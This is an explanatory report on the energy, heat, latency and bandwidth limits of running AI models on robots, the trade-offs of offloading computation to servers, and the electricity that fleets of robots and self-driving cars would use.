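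The heat also reaches parts of the chip that aren't running the model. Lu and colleagues found that each degree the graphics processor heated up warmed the ordinary processor beside it by 0.86 degrees. In a robot, that processor often handles the sensors and the fast control of the motors, so a large model in the slow layer can also slow the fast layer.

### Smaller robots

As a robot gets smaller, its battery energy falls with its volume and its ability to shed heat falls with its surface area, but the model it runs needs just as much computation.

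Suppose engineers built the example robot at half its height, with the same proportions and the same 100 W computer. Its battery would hold an eighth as much energy, 250 Wh. If the body's power draw fell in proportion to its weight, to 25 W, the robot would run for two hours instead of 6.7. At a quarter of the height, the battery would hold 31 Wh and last 18 minutes, and the computer would use 97% of the energy.

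A smaller robot is also harder to cool. A full-size humanoid has roughly as much surface as an adult, about 1.8 square metres. In still air, a surface loses around 10 W per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room, so the full-size robot could shed its 300 W with a skin 17 °C above room temperature. The half-size version's skin would have to be 28 °C above room temperature, and the quarter-size version's 92 °C above, which is hot enough to burn anyone who touched it. Fans would lower these temperatures, but they take up space and power.

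Each model therefore implies a smallest body. The battery has to hold enough energy for both the computer and the movement over the whole run time. With M for the robot's weight, P for the computer's power, T for the hours of work, b for battery energy per kilogram of robot and m for movement power per kilogram:

b × M = (P + m × M) × T

which gives

M = P × T / (b − m × T)

The next table uses NEO's proportions, 28 Wh of battery and 3.7 W of movement per kilogram, and leaves out cooling.

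| Computer | Smallest robot for 1 hour | For 2 hours | For 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board that only transmits, 25 W | 1.0 kg | 2.4 kg | 7.6 kg |
| Thor at its lowest rating, 40 W | 1.6 kg | 3.9 kg | 12 kg |
| Example robot's computer, 100 W | 4.1 kg | 9.7 kg | 30 kg |
| Datacenter processor, 1,300 W | 53 kg | 126 kg | 394 kg |

A robot that could run a datacenter processor for four hours on a charge would weigh about as much as a small horse. That is too heavy for homes, although a mining truck could carry such a processor. By the same formula, no robot with these proportions could run for more than about 7.6 hours on a charge, however large it was, because moving each extra kilogram would use up all the energy it added. Running longer would require giving more of the weight to the battery or making the robot use less energy to move.

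The TurtleBot 4, the small wheeled robot Pohland and colleagues tested, has a 26 Wh battery. Even if the wheels used no power, a 100 W computer would drain it in 16 minutes and a Thor at 40 W in 39 minutes. The Raspberry Pi with the AI accelerator from *Seeing at the Edge* could run on it for almost four hours. A robot of this size can therefore run a model that answers questions about what its camera sees, but one that needs a Thor is hardly practical.

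If a robot is small enough, the computer won't fit. *PCBot* (2024) describes a robot less than 5 cm across with a 70 milliamp-hour battery, which holds about 0.26 Wh. The robot uses 68 millijoules for each 4.7 mm step, so it can travel about 66 metres on a charge. The same battery could power a Thor at 40 W for 23 seconds, but the Thor module measures 10 by 8.7 cm, about twice the robot's width.

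Drones are light but use a lot of energy to move. A palm-sized drone might weigh 30 grams, carry a 1 Wh battery and need 8 W to hover. With these assumed figures, it could fly for seven and a half minutes. Hovering takes about 270 W for each kilogram of drone, some 70 times as much per kilogram as NEO uses to move, so the rule that computing dominates in light robots fails here unless the computer is large. A Thor running at 40 W would need five times as much power as hovering, and the drone couldn't lift it.

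Such a drone can carry a chip built for one narrow job. Xie and colleagues cite Navion, which uses a camera and motion sensors to track a nano drone's position on 2 milliwatts. That power draw would shorten the flight by about a tenth of a second. Navion doesn't help the drone follow instructions in ordinary language.

### Robots too small to see

The smallest robots with a programmable computer on board have no battery. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*, built robots measuring 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres, about the size of a single-celled paramecium, and powered them by shining light on tiny solar cells. Each robot gets about 100 nanowatts, a billionth of what the example robot's computer draws, and uses around 60 of those nanowatts for propulsion. Its electrodes pass a current through the surrounding liquid, creating a flow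 that carries the robot along at 3 to 5 micrometres a second.

The onboard computer has roughly 500 bits of memory, with room for 32 instructions and 16 small numbers. It can add, subtract, compare and jump to another instruction. To save memory, it has special single commands for measuring the temperature, running the propulsion for a set number of cycles, and sending out a number by wiggling the robot in a pattern that a camera can read. In one experiment, the robots searched for warmth by moving along an arc when they sensed falling temperatures and turning in place once they found a warmer spot.

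Very small robots can therefore be autonomous in the sense that they react to their surroundings without outside control, but they are nowhere near able to run a general robot model. An 8-bit π0.7 would need 80 million times their memory. They also have far too little power. At Thor's peak 8-bit efficiency, about 4 trillion FLOP/J, one π0.7 run takes about two joules. If a robot used all 100 nanowatts for computing at that efficiency, it could produce one action chunk every eight months.

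Lassiter and colleagues chose an old manufacturing process for their chip because smaller transistors leak more current when idle, and leakage already uses much of the processor's power. They estimate that a more advanced process could provide nearly 100 times as much memory if designers kept the leakage down. That would be enough for programs of a few thousand lines, but π0.7 would still be 800,000 times too large. Swarms of microscopic robots could still behave intelligently as a group if a larger computer planned for them. The team can already send different programs to different types of robot by flashing a light.

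### What software and chip design can save

Running a chip a little slower can save energy. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) found that lowering the clock speed of a fanless Raspberry Pi by 25% reduced the frame rate by about 15% and power use by about 26%. Each frame therefore took about 13% less energy, and the chip stayed cooler.

Running a board much slower can waste energy, because some of its parts draw power for as long as the job lasts. *Pagoda* (2025) reports that an AGX Orin running a small language model at full power drew 62.2 W and took 1.9 seconds per batch, or 119 joules. In a very slow mode it drew only 15.6 W but took 16.7 seconds, or 260 joules. The slow mode would suit a robot that struggled to stay cool and had plenty of time, but each batch would use more than twice as much of the battery's energy.

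*CREATE* goes further by lowering the chip's voltage until the chip makes mistakes. A chip's power falls roughly with the square of its voltage, but at low voltage some calculations don't finish in time and come out wrong. Xie and colleagues limit the damage in three ways. They add circuits that detect and clear implausibly large results. They change the planning model's parameters to spread out the extreme values that make it fragile. They also raise or lower the voltage during the task, depending on how well the current step can tolerate errors.

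The main tests used an AI agent that plays Minecraft, with at least 100 attempts per setting, and other tests applied parts of the method to four robot models. At 0.75 volts instead of the normal 0.9, the unprotected agent almost always failed. The first two protections together restored it to 97% of its usual success rate. With all three, the energy used for arithmetic fell by 40.6% on average at the lowest voltages that kept performance acceptable. Memory uses energy too, so the saving for the whole chip was 29.5% to 37.3%.

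Xie and colleagues estimate that this would lengthen battery life by 15% to 30% in robots whose computers use at least as much energy as their motors. The example robot's computer uses half as much energy as its body, so it would gain less. Cutting its 300 W power draw by 30 to 37 W would extend its run time from 6.7 hours to between 7.4 and 7.6 hours, or by 11% to 14%. The energy figures come from simulations of a chip designed for the method. Because the method needs new circuits, a software update could not add it to an existing Thor.

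Better movement software could save the example robot the same 30 W by making it move 15% more efficiently, for instance by planning shorter reaches or choosing a standing posture that strains its motors less.

### What better batteries could add

Figure reports that it raised the energy density of its humanoid robots' batteries by 94% over three generations. Some of that gain came from packaging. The first pack sat in a backpack and used bulky modules, while the current one is inside the torso and its case serves as part of the robot's frame. These savings are hard to repeat, so the next doubling will probably have to come mostly from the cells. LG Energy Solution (2026), which sells cells for humanoids, points to chemistries with more than 90% nickel, which store more energy in the same weight and space than the cheaper iron-phosphate type.

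Safety rules may limit battery size before weight does, at least in homes. According to Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, two industry standards set 1 kWh as the threshold for a large battery, a kind usually found only in commercial and industrial settings. Exponent warns that a humanoid's pack may exceed the threshold "many times over", although Figure 03's is only 2.3 times the threshold. NEO's and the H2 Plus's are both just under it, possibly by design. If home robots had to stay below 1 kWh, the example robot would run for 3.3 hours with its onboard computer and 4.4 hours with a transmitter.

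Where larger batteries are acceptable, better cells would help small robots most. If batteries held twice as much energy for the same weight, the example robot would run for 13.3 hours instead of 6.7. The smallest NEO-like robot that could run a 100 W computer for four hours would weigh under 10 kg instead of 30 kg, because a lighter robot also needs less energy to move. However, it would have less than half as much skin through which to release the computer's 100 W of heat.

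## Moving the computing off the robot

Bill Huang, founder of the cloud-robot company CloudMinds, argued for moving a robot's computing off its body before 5G or today's robot models existed, in the Scientific American essay *Robots with Their Heads in the Clouds*. He reasoned that a silicon computer equal to the human brain would weigh a million times as much as the brain and use a million times as much power, about 40 megawatts, so no robot could carry one. But because electronics work roughly a million times faster than nerves, one such computer could think for a million robots, with the mobile network as their nervous system. By his figures, nerve signals take 50 to 300 milliseconds to travel through the body, while a 4G network can send a message thousands of kilometres in less than 100.

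The million-fold penalty is hard to defend because Huang derived it from the electric currents in nerves and chips, and current is a poor guide to the energy that a useful calculation takes. Computing at Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take about 250 watts at Thor's peak 8-bit efficiency, which is too much for the example robot's computer but far less than 40 megawatts. Huang's idea of sharing is easier to defend. A robot runs its model in short bursts, so a server can work for other robots in between. The server can also be far bigger than any computer a robot could power or cool.

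### Who computes where

Robot companies have made opposite choices about where to run their models. Figure's *Helix* describes its model as the first VLA to run entirely on low-power processors inside the robot, and Chiam and colleagues report that Figure still runs its models there. Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on an H100 outside the robot, and Nvidia's DreamZero needs two GB200s to keep up with a moving robot.

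Grover and colleagues cite Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, which controls two robot arms without a network connection. Chiam and colleagues still expect Google DeepMind and Nvidia to run their heaviest models in datacenters, but think smaller companies such as Dyna and Sunday may keep their computing onboard at first, because their robots do narrow jobs in places the companies can control.

It isn't clear yet that the larger models justify moving the computing off the robot. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's newest model, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. If Helix 2.5 runs onboard like the original Helix, a model that fits in a robot can already do some housework in an unfamiliar home, though a larger one might fail less often.

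### The delay budget

A robot that sends its images elsewhere has to wait for a chain of steps before it gets a new action chunk:

delay = capture + compression + upload + distance + queue + inference + return

- **Capture.** A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces one every 33 ms, so the latest image is 17 ms old on average.
- **Compression.** The robot shrinks the images and the server unpacks them. The calculation below assumes 10 ms for both.
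- **Upload.** This is the radio link's own delay plus the size of the images divided by the uplink speed. Jiang and colleagues model 5G with a delay of 10 ms and an uplink of 80 megabits per second (Mbps). Their totals imply about 46 kilobytes for three small camera images, which take another 4.6 ms to send.
- **Distance.** Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A server 3,000 km away adds 15 ms in each direction, and more in practice because cables don't run straight.
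- **Queue.** The server may be busy with another robot. The calculation assumes 20 ms.
- **Inference.** π0.7 takes up to 127 ms on an H100.
- **Return.** The actions fill only a few kilobytes, but they face the radio delay and the distance again.

The table adds these up for π0.7. Its last column uses the 100 ms each way that Jiang and colleagues assume for a slow cloud connection.

| Step | Server in the building, Wi-Fi 6 | Datacenter 3,000 km away, 5G | Slow cloud connection, 5G |
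|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 17 ms | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Compression | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Upload | 4 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Distance | 0 ms | 15 ms | 100 ms |
| Queue | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Inference | 127 ms | 127 ms | 127 ms |
| Return | 4 ms | 25 ms | 110 ms |
| Total | 182 ms | 229 ms | 399 ms |

Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 ms, so the first two arrangements would work, but the slow connection would not. Moving the server from the building to another part of the continent adds 47 ms, but a server that ran the model twice as fast would more than offset this by saving 64 ms.

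Offloading a small model doesn't save much time. Jiang and colleagues calculated that π0 would take 53 ms on a Thor inside the robot, 28 ms on a B100 reached over 5G, and 73 ms on a B100 reached over 4G. They concluded that a server is usually faster, but they assumed an idle network, with a round trip of 7 ms for Wi-Fi 6. Grover and colleagues cite 30 to 80 ms. Onboard software has also improved. The 53 ms was a theoretical best case with 16-bit numbers, and *PhyAI* (2026) reports that specialised software actually runs π0 on a Thor in 49.5 ms with 8-bit numbers. The case for a server is much stronger with a heavy model such as DreamZero.

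### How action chunks hide delay

While it waits, the robot can carry out the rest of its current chunk. π0.7's chunks contain 50 actions, enough for one second of movement on most of Physical Intelligence's robots. If the robot sends new images halfway through a chunk, it still has half a second of movement left.

The difficulty comes when the robot switches to the new chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that is passing over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that would take it under. An abrupt switch would jerk the arm, and averaging the two plans would steer it towards the obstacle.

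Their method, real-time chunking, prevents this by making each new chunk continue the old one:

1. The robot estimates from recent delays how many actions it will carry out before the new chunk arrives.
2. The model copies those actions into the start of the new chunk and keeps them fixed.
3. It generates the rest to fit, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. The old plan still influences the next few actions, but its influence fades over the course of the chunk.

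The method works only if the delay is at most half the length of a chunk, or 500 ms for a one-second chunk. If a chunk has H actions and the delay lasts d of them, the robot must carry out at least d and at most H − d actions between one request and the next, which is possible only if d is no more than half of H.

Black and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on two-armed robots doing six jobs, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. The model ran on a computer elsewhere on the local network, which added 10 to 20 ms of delay. They then deliberately added another 100 or 200 ms. Over 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time, real-time chunking got as much done with the extra delay as without it. Robots that paused between chunks slowed steadily as the delay increased. Robots that averaged successive chunks shook so violently that they triggered their protective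 stop.

Even when the robot moves smoothly, it is acting on old images. If a cup slips off a table just after the robot has taken an image, it reaches the floor in about 400 ms. With a new chunk every half second, the robot may not take its next image for 500 ms, and it then needs another 200 ms to react. A robot with the same model onboard would probably miss the cup too, so requesting new chunks more often would help more than a faster network. But the robot would then have to send more images, and the server would have to do more work.

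### Why balance stays on the robot

Sending actions in chunks can't compensate for the delay in the controls that keep a robot upright. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers of control. The top one interprets the scene and the instruction, the middle one sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and the bottom one handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

At that rate the bottom layer has one millisecond per command. Even if the radio and the server took no time, the server would have to be within 100 km for light to get there and back within that millisecond. Wi-Fi 6 alone takes 3.5 ms each way.

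A late correction also has to be larger. A humanoid whose centre of mass is a metre off the ground behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, so once it starts to tip, its lean nearly doubles every 200 ms. Black and colleagues tested their method on legged movement only in simulation.

Balance takes very little computing. Figure's bottom layer has 10 million parameters, so running it 1,000 times a second takes about 20 billion FLOP/s, or 0.004% of Thor's 8-bit peak. Moving it off the robot would save almost nothing. The same is true of simple safety rules, such as stopping when an arm meets unexpected resistance.

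Most offloading designs therefore separate the slow layers of the robot's software from the fast ones. An uneven connection does little harm as long as new plans keep reaching the robot.

### Tests on worse networks

Pohland and colleagues measured how a worse network affects robot performance. They ran π0.5 for the tape task on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer from Nvidia, and the arms succeeded 80% of the time over a near-perfect connection. When they added a delay averaging 10 ms each way, with a standard deviation of 15 ms, success fell to 70%. Replacing the DGX Spark with an A100 brought success back to 80% on the same poor network, because the faster processor made up for the lost time. The obstacle test showed a similar pattern, with success falling from 100% to 80%.

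The drop from 80% to 70% with an average round trip of 20 ms seems odd, because Black and colleagues added 200 ms without harm and both teams used π0.5 with real-time chunking. Chance may explain it. If these runs had 20 attempts each, as the team's other tests did, the difference is two attempts. Variation in the delay could also explain it. Real-time chunking predicts the next delay from recent ones, which works well when every message is 200 ms late but badly when the delay varies. Chiam and colleagues call this variation, known as *jitter*, the biggest enemy of offloading.

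The amount of data is a harder problem. Three cameras recording 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second produce about 660 Mbps of raw video. Pohland and colleagues reduced this to about 100 Mbps with lossless compression, and the arms again succeeded 80% of the time. Ordinary lossy video compression reduced it to 12 or 6.5 Mbps, but the arms then failed more often. Across the manipulation and mapping tests, compression lowered accuracy by up to nearly 20%. A model trained on compressed images might do better.

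The mapping test shows which details a robot can most easily do without. At full quality (15 frames a second and 20.3 Mbps), the robot's map contained 59 different objects. The table gives the share of those objects the robot still found with less data.

| Image size | Frames per second | Uplink | Objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480 | 10 | 13.7 Mbps | 91.5% |
| 640 × 480 | 5 | 7.2 Mbps | 89.8% |
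| 320 × 240 | 15 | 5.4 Mbps | 84.7% |
| 640 × 480 | 1 | 1.8 Mbps | 71.2% |
| 160 × 120 | 15 | 1.7 Mbps | 81.4% |

At about 1.7 Mbps, a moving robot that had to notice everything it passed did better with small images sent often than with large ones sent rarely. A robot threading a needle would presumably do better with the large images.

Robots sharing a network also delay each other's messages. Pohland and colleagues had several devices send 50 Mbps each over one Wi-Fi 6 access point and timed the messages of another device that was otherwise idle. Its average round-trip time rose to nearly 25 ms, with a standard deviation of up to 50 ms, even though they had tuned the network for low delay and ensured that no neighbouring access point interfered.

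### How many robots can share a server

A server can often handle several robots' requests at once. In tests by Pohland and colleagues, an A100 took 63 ms to produce one π0.5 chunk, 96 ms to produce two together and 158 ms to produce four. Four robots could share the A100, and each would wait only about 10% longer for a chunk than with its own Thor. Handling the requests together saves time because the processor reads the model's parameters from memory only once for all four robots.

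The A100 could serve more than four robots, because serving four would leave it idle most of the time. If each robot needs a new chunk every half second, the processor has time for three groups of four, or 12 robots. A request that just missed one group would then wait up to 158 ms for the next to start and take about 316 ms in all. Real-time chunking still worked with roughly that much delay.

Sharing works less well for other kinds of models. SAM, which finds the outlines of objects in an image, took four times as long for four images as for one. The same is true of DreamZero, because a single robot's video already uses the arithmetic units fully.

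Chiam and colleagues tested the DreamZero case in September 2026 on a B300, one of Nvidia's current datacenter processors, which served the robots one at a time. They assumed a network round trip of 10 ms, so the server would have to be on the premises. They set the time limit for a reply at 1.6 seconds, the duration of the movement in each chunk. The B300 could serve seven robots, with 99% of replies arriving within 1.16 seconds and none missing the limit.

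Seven robots are probably too many if they have to react to anything. A reply that takes 1.16 seconds contains movements planned for the scene as it was 1.16 seconds earlier, whereas Ye and colleagues aim for a delay of less than about 200 ms. Real-time chunking could not smooth over a 1.16-second delay either, because it can handle delays of only up to half a chunk, or 0.8 seconds for a 1.6-second chunk.

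Better scheduling might recover much of the difference. If seven robots each need a chunk every 1.6 seconds, the processor can spend at most 0.23 seconds on each, so most of a 1.16-second delay must be waiting time. A server that scheduled when each robot sent its images could keep requests from arriving at the same time, and replies might then take about a quarter of a second. Robots that requested chunks more often would still need more of the processor's time, so fewer could share it.

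The quality of the movements is also uncertain. To reach this speed, Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero with a single denoising step but without the retraining that Ye and colleagues used to make one step good enough. They didn't check whether a robot could complete its tasks this way. The chunks would also have to arrive on time very reliably. A robot goes through 36,000 chunks in a 16-hour day, so if even one in 10,000 came too late, it would freeze three or four times.

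A server that runs different programs needs rules about which gets priority. When Pohland and colleagues let the mapping software share the A100 with π0.5 without restriction, each π0.5 chunk took more than three times as long. Reserving 90% of the processor for π0.5 cut the slowdown to 3%, but each map update then took 3.6 times as long. That may be acceptable, since delaying a map update does less harm than delaying commands to a moving arm.

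### What a fleet would send

Suppose the example robot sends video at 6.5 Mbps, the lowest rate in the tape tests, throughout its 16-hour day:

6.5 Mbps × 57,600 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 47 gigabytes a day, or 17 terabytes a year

A million such robots would send 17 exabytes (million terabytes) a year, adding less than 1% to the traffic on the world's mobile networks, which now carry very roughly 2 to 3 zettabytes (billion terabytes) a year. A billion robots would send 17 zettabytes a year, raising total traffic to about seven to nine times its present level.

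The comparison understates how much more upload capacity the network would need, because most of today's traffic consists of downloads. If uploads make up a tenth of it, a billion robots would send some 60 to 85 times as much data as all phones and other mobile devices do now. Chiam and colleagues note that mobile chips have historically favoured download speed because most traffic is downloads, and that a robot would need several transmitting antennas, partly because its own body can block the signal.

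Yearly totals also don't show where the traffic is. A robot's connection depends on the capacity of its *cell*, the area that one mobile antenna serves. If a 5G cell has 100 megahertz of spectrum, reserves a quarter of the time for uploads and carries 3 bits per second for each hertz, its robots and phones share 75 Mbps of upload capacity. That is close to the 80 Mbps that Jiang and colleagues give for a 5G connection. At 80 Mbps, one cell could carry compressed video from 12 robots, but not lossless video from even one.

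A billion robots would be about one for every eight people, so a city district with 5,000 people per square kilometre would have roughly 600 robots in the same area. If they all worked at once, their video would take 4,000 Mbps. That would fill the upload capacity of 50 cells, with nothing left for phones. Operators can add smaller cells and give uploads a larger share of each cell's time, but a fifty-fold gap is too wide to close cheaply. Continuous video over public mobile networks is therefore not a realistic way to run a billion robots.

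### Ways to send less

The simplest remedy is to keep the video off the mobile network. A factory can put a server in the building, and a household can connect its robot through Wi-Fi and its fixed broadband line. Jiang and colleagues assume that a Wi-Fi 6 access point has 560 Mbps of uplink, which in theory could carry 86 robots sending 6.5 Mbps each, although delays would increase well before the number of robots reached 86.

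A household could keep the computer at home. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a robot would get its π0 actions sooner from an RTX 4090 graphics card over Wi-Fi than from a Thor on board. The card could use a wall socket for power and a fan for cooling, and no video would leave the house. However, the card would be idle whenever the robot was, so the household would lose most of the benefit of sharing.

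The robot can also send images only when the model uses them. Streaming video at 30 frames a second wastes bandwidth if the model processes images only two or three times a second. π0.7's images have four times as many pixels as π0's, so a set of three should take about 185 kilobytes if file size grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Sending two sets a second would then take about 3 Mbps.

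Sending images only for planning reduces data transmission far more. π0.7's optional image model, which does most of the system's computing, needs new images only about every four seconds, and the robot keeps moving while the model runs. A robot that offloaded only this model would send less than 0.4 Mbps. The table compares these options for a robot that works 16 hours a day.

| What the robot sends | Uplink | Robots per 80 Mbps cell | A billion robots, per year |
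|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless video | 100 Mbps | 0 | 263 ZB |
| Compressed video, higher quality | 12 Mbps | 6 | 32 ZB |
| Compressed video, lower quality | 6.5 Mbps | 12 | 17 ZB |
| Images for each action chunk | 3 Mbps | 27 | 8 ZB |
| Images for planning only | 0.37 Mbps | 216 | 1 ZB |

If the 600 robots in the city district sent images only for planning, they would need about three cells instead of 50. That is still a lot for one new use of the network, but home broadband could carry most of the traffic.

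A small predictor on the robot can reduce the number of requests further. In *VLA-ULAP* (2026), a very small local model produces some of the movements, and the robot calls the large model only occasionally. *VLA-ULAP* estimates from tests on two real tasks that this cuts inference energy by about 70%. Nearly all of that energy goes to the large model, so the robot must be calling it about 70% less often. The robot's traffic should fall by a similar amount if it sends images only with each call.

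Another popular idea is to send *features*, the lists of numbers that the model computes from an image, instead of the image itself. With today's models, this usually means sending more data. π0's main network represents each token by 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the 768 tokens from three cameras fill 3.1 megabytes, nearly 70 times as much as the compressed images, and would take 315 ms to upload over 5G.

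Splitting the model at a later point has the same drawback. Jiang and colleagues considered running π0's main network on a server and its action expert on the robot. The robot then has to download the main network's intermediate results, which takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. A Thor could run the whole model in 53 ms. Developers could train a model to produce much more compact features, but these would have to keep the small details the robot needs for precise work. A sentence such as "open the fridge door" is even more compact, which is another reason to put the split between planning and movement.

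### When the link fails

A robot that loses its connection has only the rest of its current chunk left to execute, which is at most a second of movement with π0.7 and 1.6 seconds with DreamZero. Chiam and colleagues list three safeguards that must run on the robot itself: a watchdog timer that reacts when a reply is late, a regular "heartbeat" signal whose absence means the link is down, and an age limit beyond which the robot rejects remote actions. They also say the robot needs simple local controls to fall back on.

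What the robot should do next depends on its body and its task. A robot arm on a bench can hold its position, and a wheeled robot can brake. A humanoid has to keep balancing, and if it is carrying a pan of hot oil across a kitchen, stopping in place may not be safe. It needs enough intelligence onboard to put the pan down, and running the hardware for that uses some of the energy that offloading saves. With a Thor at its lowest power setting instead of a 25 W board, the example robot would run for 8.3 hours on a charge instead of 8.9.

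Short interruptions will be common in any large fleet. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly a minute in a 16-hour day. If a billion robots were working over such connections, about a million would be disconnected at any moment. Movement also causes interruptions, because switching between access points can briefly use up the whole delay budget.

Outages also tend to hit many robots at once, because a faulty server or access point can stop everything in a warehouse, while a faulty onboard computer stops one machine. An attacker who took over a shared server could likewise control every robot it served. In an essay in Scientific American, Huang argued that cloud robots must detect such a takeover instantly and shut down.

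In some places, robots can't offload their computing. Farms, mines and collapsed buildings often have poor network coverage or none, and they are also far from a charger, so the robots that would gain most from saving battery power often have to carry their own computers.

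## The electricity a fleet would use

Wherever a robot's model runs, a power station has to supply it. Three MIT researchers were the first to work out what onboard computers could add up to in a very large fleet, in their case of self-driving cars. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, multiplied four factors:

emissions = number of cars × computer power × hours driven × carbon intensity

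Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas released for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Without that factor, the formula gives the electricity itself.

### The estimate for self-driving cars

If a billion cars each drove for an hour a day with a computer that draws 840 W, the computers would cause about 140 million tonnes of emissions a year, as much as all the world's datacenters did in 2018. If each computer drew 2.5 kW, 335 million cars would cause the same emissions.

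The cars' computers would match the datacenters in emissions but use more electricity. The formula gives 307 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year for the cars, while Sudhakar and colleagues put datacenters at 205 TWh in 2018. Their emissions and electricity figures for datacenters imply about 680 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, well above the world average they apply to the cars, so the two figures probably don't cover quite the same things. The fleet would use as much electricity as the datacenters if each car's computer drew about 560 W.

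Nobody knows the true inputs for a fleet that doesn't exist yet. The researchers therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws each input at random from a plausible range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. They used a million draws, with these inputs:

- **Cars.** The world had 1.2 billion vehicles in 2015, and the share that drove themselves ranged up to 95%.
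- **Hours.** The average was 0.79 hours a day, as for American vehicles, and 95% of the draws fell within 40% of it.
- **Carbon intensity.** This stayed close to 471 grams per kilowatt-hour, the world average in 2019.
- **Computer power.** The researchers measured the time and power that a vision network needed on an Nvidia graphics card and scaled the result to Nvidia's more efficient DRIVE Orin car computer. They then multiplied it up for an average of 8 to 16 cameras, 10 to 100 tasks, and 30 or 60 frames a second.

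With 8 cameras, 10 tasks, 60 frames a second and 95% adoption, emissions averaged about twice those of the 2018 datacenters. That implies roughly 1.8 kW per car. The heavier workloads gave higher figures.

Sudhakar and colleagues also calculated the break-even computer power, at which the cars' emissions would equal the datacenters'. At 95% adoption, the break-even was below 1.2 kW in 90% of scenarios, so a fleet of 1.2 kW computers would emit more than the datacenters in nine cases out of ten. With average inputs, the break-even is about 0.9 kW. To keep emissions under the 2018 level in nine cases out of ten, the computers would have to stay below about 0.7 kW.

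### What has dated

The datacenter baseline has more than doubled. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), datacenters used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030, from the agency's November outlook. The billion cars' 307 TWh would be 63% of datacenter use in 2025 and less than a third of likely use in 2030.

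The modelled workload is also old. It used a network whose shared part has about 5 million parameters, a thousandth of π0.7's, and ran it separately on every camera image. Sudhakar and colleagues gave the example of a car that runs ten networks on ten cameras 60 times a second. The car makes 21.6 million inferences in an hour, so a billion cars each driven for an hour a day would make 21.6 quadrillion a day, compared with trillions in Facebook's datacenters. The example robot would make fewer than 200,000 in 16 hours with π0.7, but each would take far more computing, so the number of inferences is a poor guide to energy use.

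The modelled power is hard to check against real cars because companies rarely publish the figure, though Sudhakar and colleagues urged them to. In 2019 Tesla reported about 72 W for the computer in its cars, which still needed an attentive driver. A billion of those computers, running for an hour a day, would use only 26 TWh a year. Driverless cars usually carry more sensors and backup computers, so they probably draw several times as much power, but the simulation's lightest workload implies 1.8 kW, which is 25 times Tesla's figure. The simulation's results are better treated as a warning about how much electricity heavy software could use than as a forecast.

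The formula itself has aged well, since it needs only a new set of inputs.

### A billion example robots

The example robot uses 4.8 kWh a day, or about 1,750 kWh a year if it works every day. That is roughly half the electricity a typical European household uses.

A billion robots would use 1,750 TWh a year, including about 580 TWh for their computers. World electricity use was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The robots would add about 6% to that, and their computers alone about 2%. The computers would use 20% more than all datacenters did in 2025, but much less than datacenters are expected to use in 2030. Charging losses of 10% would raise the fleet's total to about 1,950 TWh.

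Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects world demand to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030. A billion robots would take up about 19 months of that growth. Renewable sources alone should add about 1,000 TWh a year, according to *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration.

A fleet of a million robots would use 1.75 TWh, about 0.006% of the world's electricity, and Musk's 100 million would use 175 TWh, or 0.6%. Bank of America's 3 billion would use over 5,200 TWh, about 18% of the present total. The total will presumably be much larger by 2060.

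Robot owners could also afford to outbid most other buyers of electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the example robot uses about $260 of electricity a year, or 4.5 cents per working hour. By comparison, the IEA puts the price of existing industrial humanoids at $100,000 or more, and some makers hope to reach $20,000 to $30,000. Even if electricity became ten times as expensive, it would cost 45 cents per working hour, still far less than the value of an hour's useful work. A shortage would be more likely to price out aluminium smelters than robots.

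### How the total changes with the assumptions

The fleet total is a product, so doubling any factor doubles it, and if three factors are each twice as high as they should be, the total is eight times too high. For a billion robots that work 16 hours a day, each extra watt per robot adds almost 6 TWh a year. The table shows the total for different power levels and working hours.

| A billion robots | Whole fleet, per year | Computers only |
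|---|---|---|
| Example robot, 300 W for 16 hours a day | 1,750 TWh | 580 TWh |
| Same robot, 4 hours a day | 440 TWh | 150 TWh |
| Same robot, 24 hours a day | 2,630 TWh | 880 TWh |
| Same body with a 40 W computer, 16 hours | 1,400 TWh | 230 TWh |
| Figure 03's average draw, 460 W for 16 hours | 2,690 TWh | 580 TWh |
| NEO's average draw, 210 W for 4 hours | 310 TWh | 150 TWh |

The last two rows assume a 100 W computer. By coincidence, a billion NEOs that each emptied their battery once a day would use as much electricity as the computers in the billion cars.

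The fleet's electricity use depends most on how many hours the robots work, which depends on who buys them. If household robots work four hours a day and all others work 16, a billion robots would use about 1,650 TWh a year under Morgan Stanley's forecast that 80 million will be in homes. They would use about 940 TWh under Bank of America's forecast that 62% will be in homes.

Standby power could undo some of the saving. A household robot might keep a 25 W board running for the 20 hours a day it isn't working, so that it can hear its owner call. A billion such robots would use about 180 TWh a year on standby, more than their computers use during the four hours of work. Phones and smart speakers already listen on far less power, so better design could avoid much of this use.

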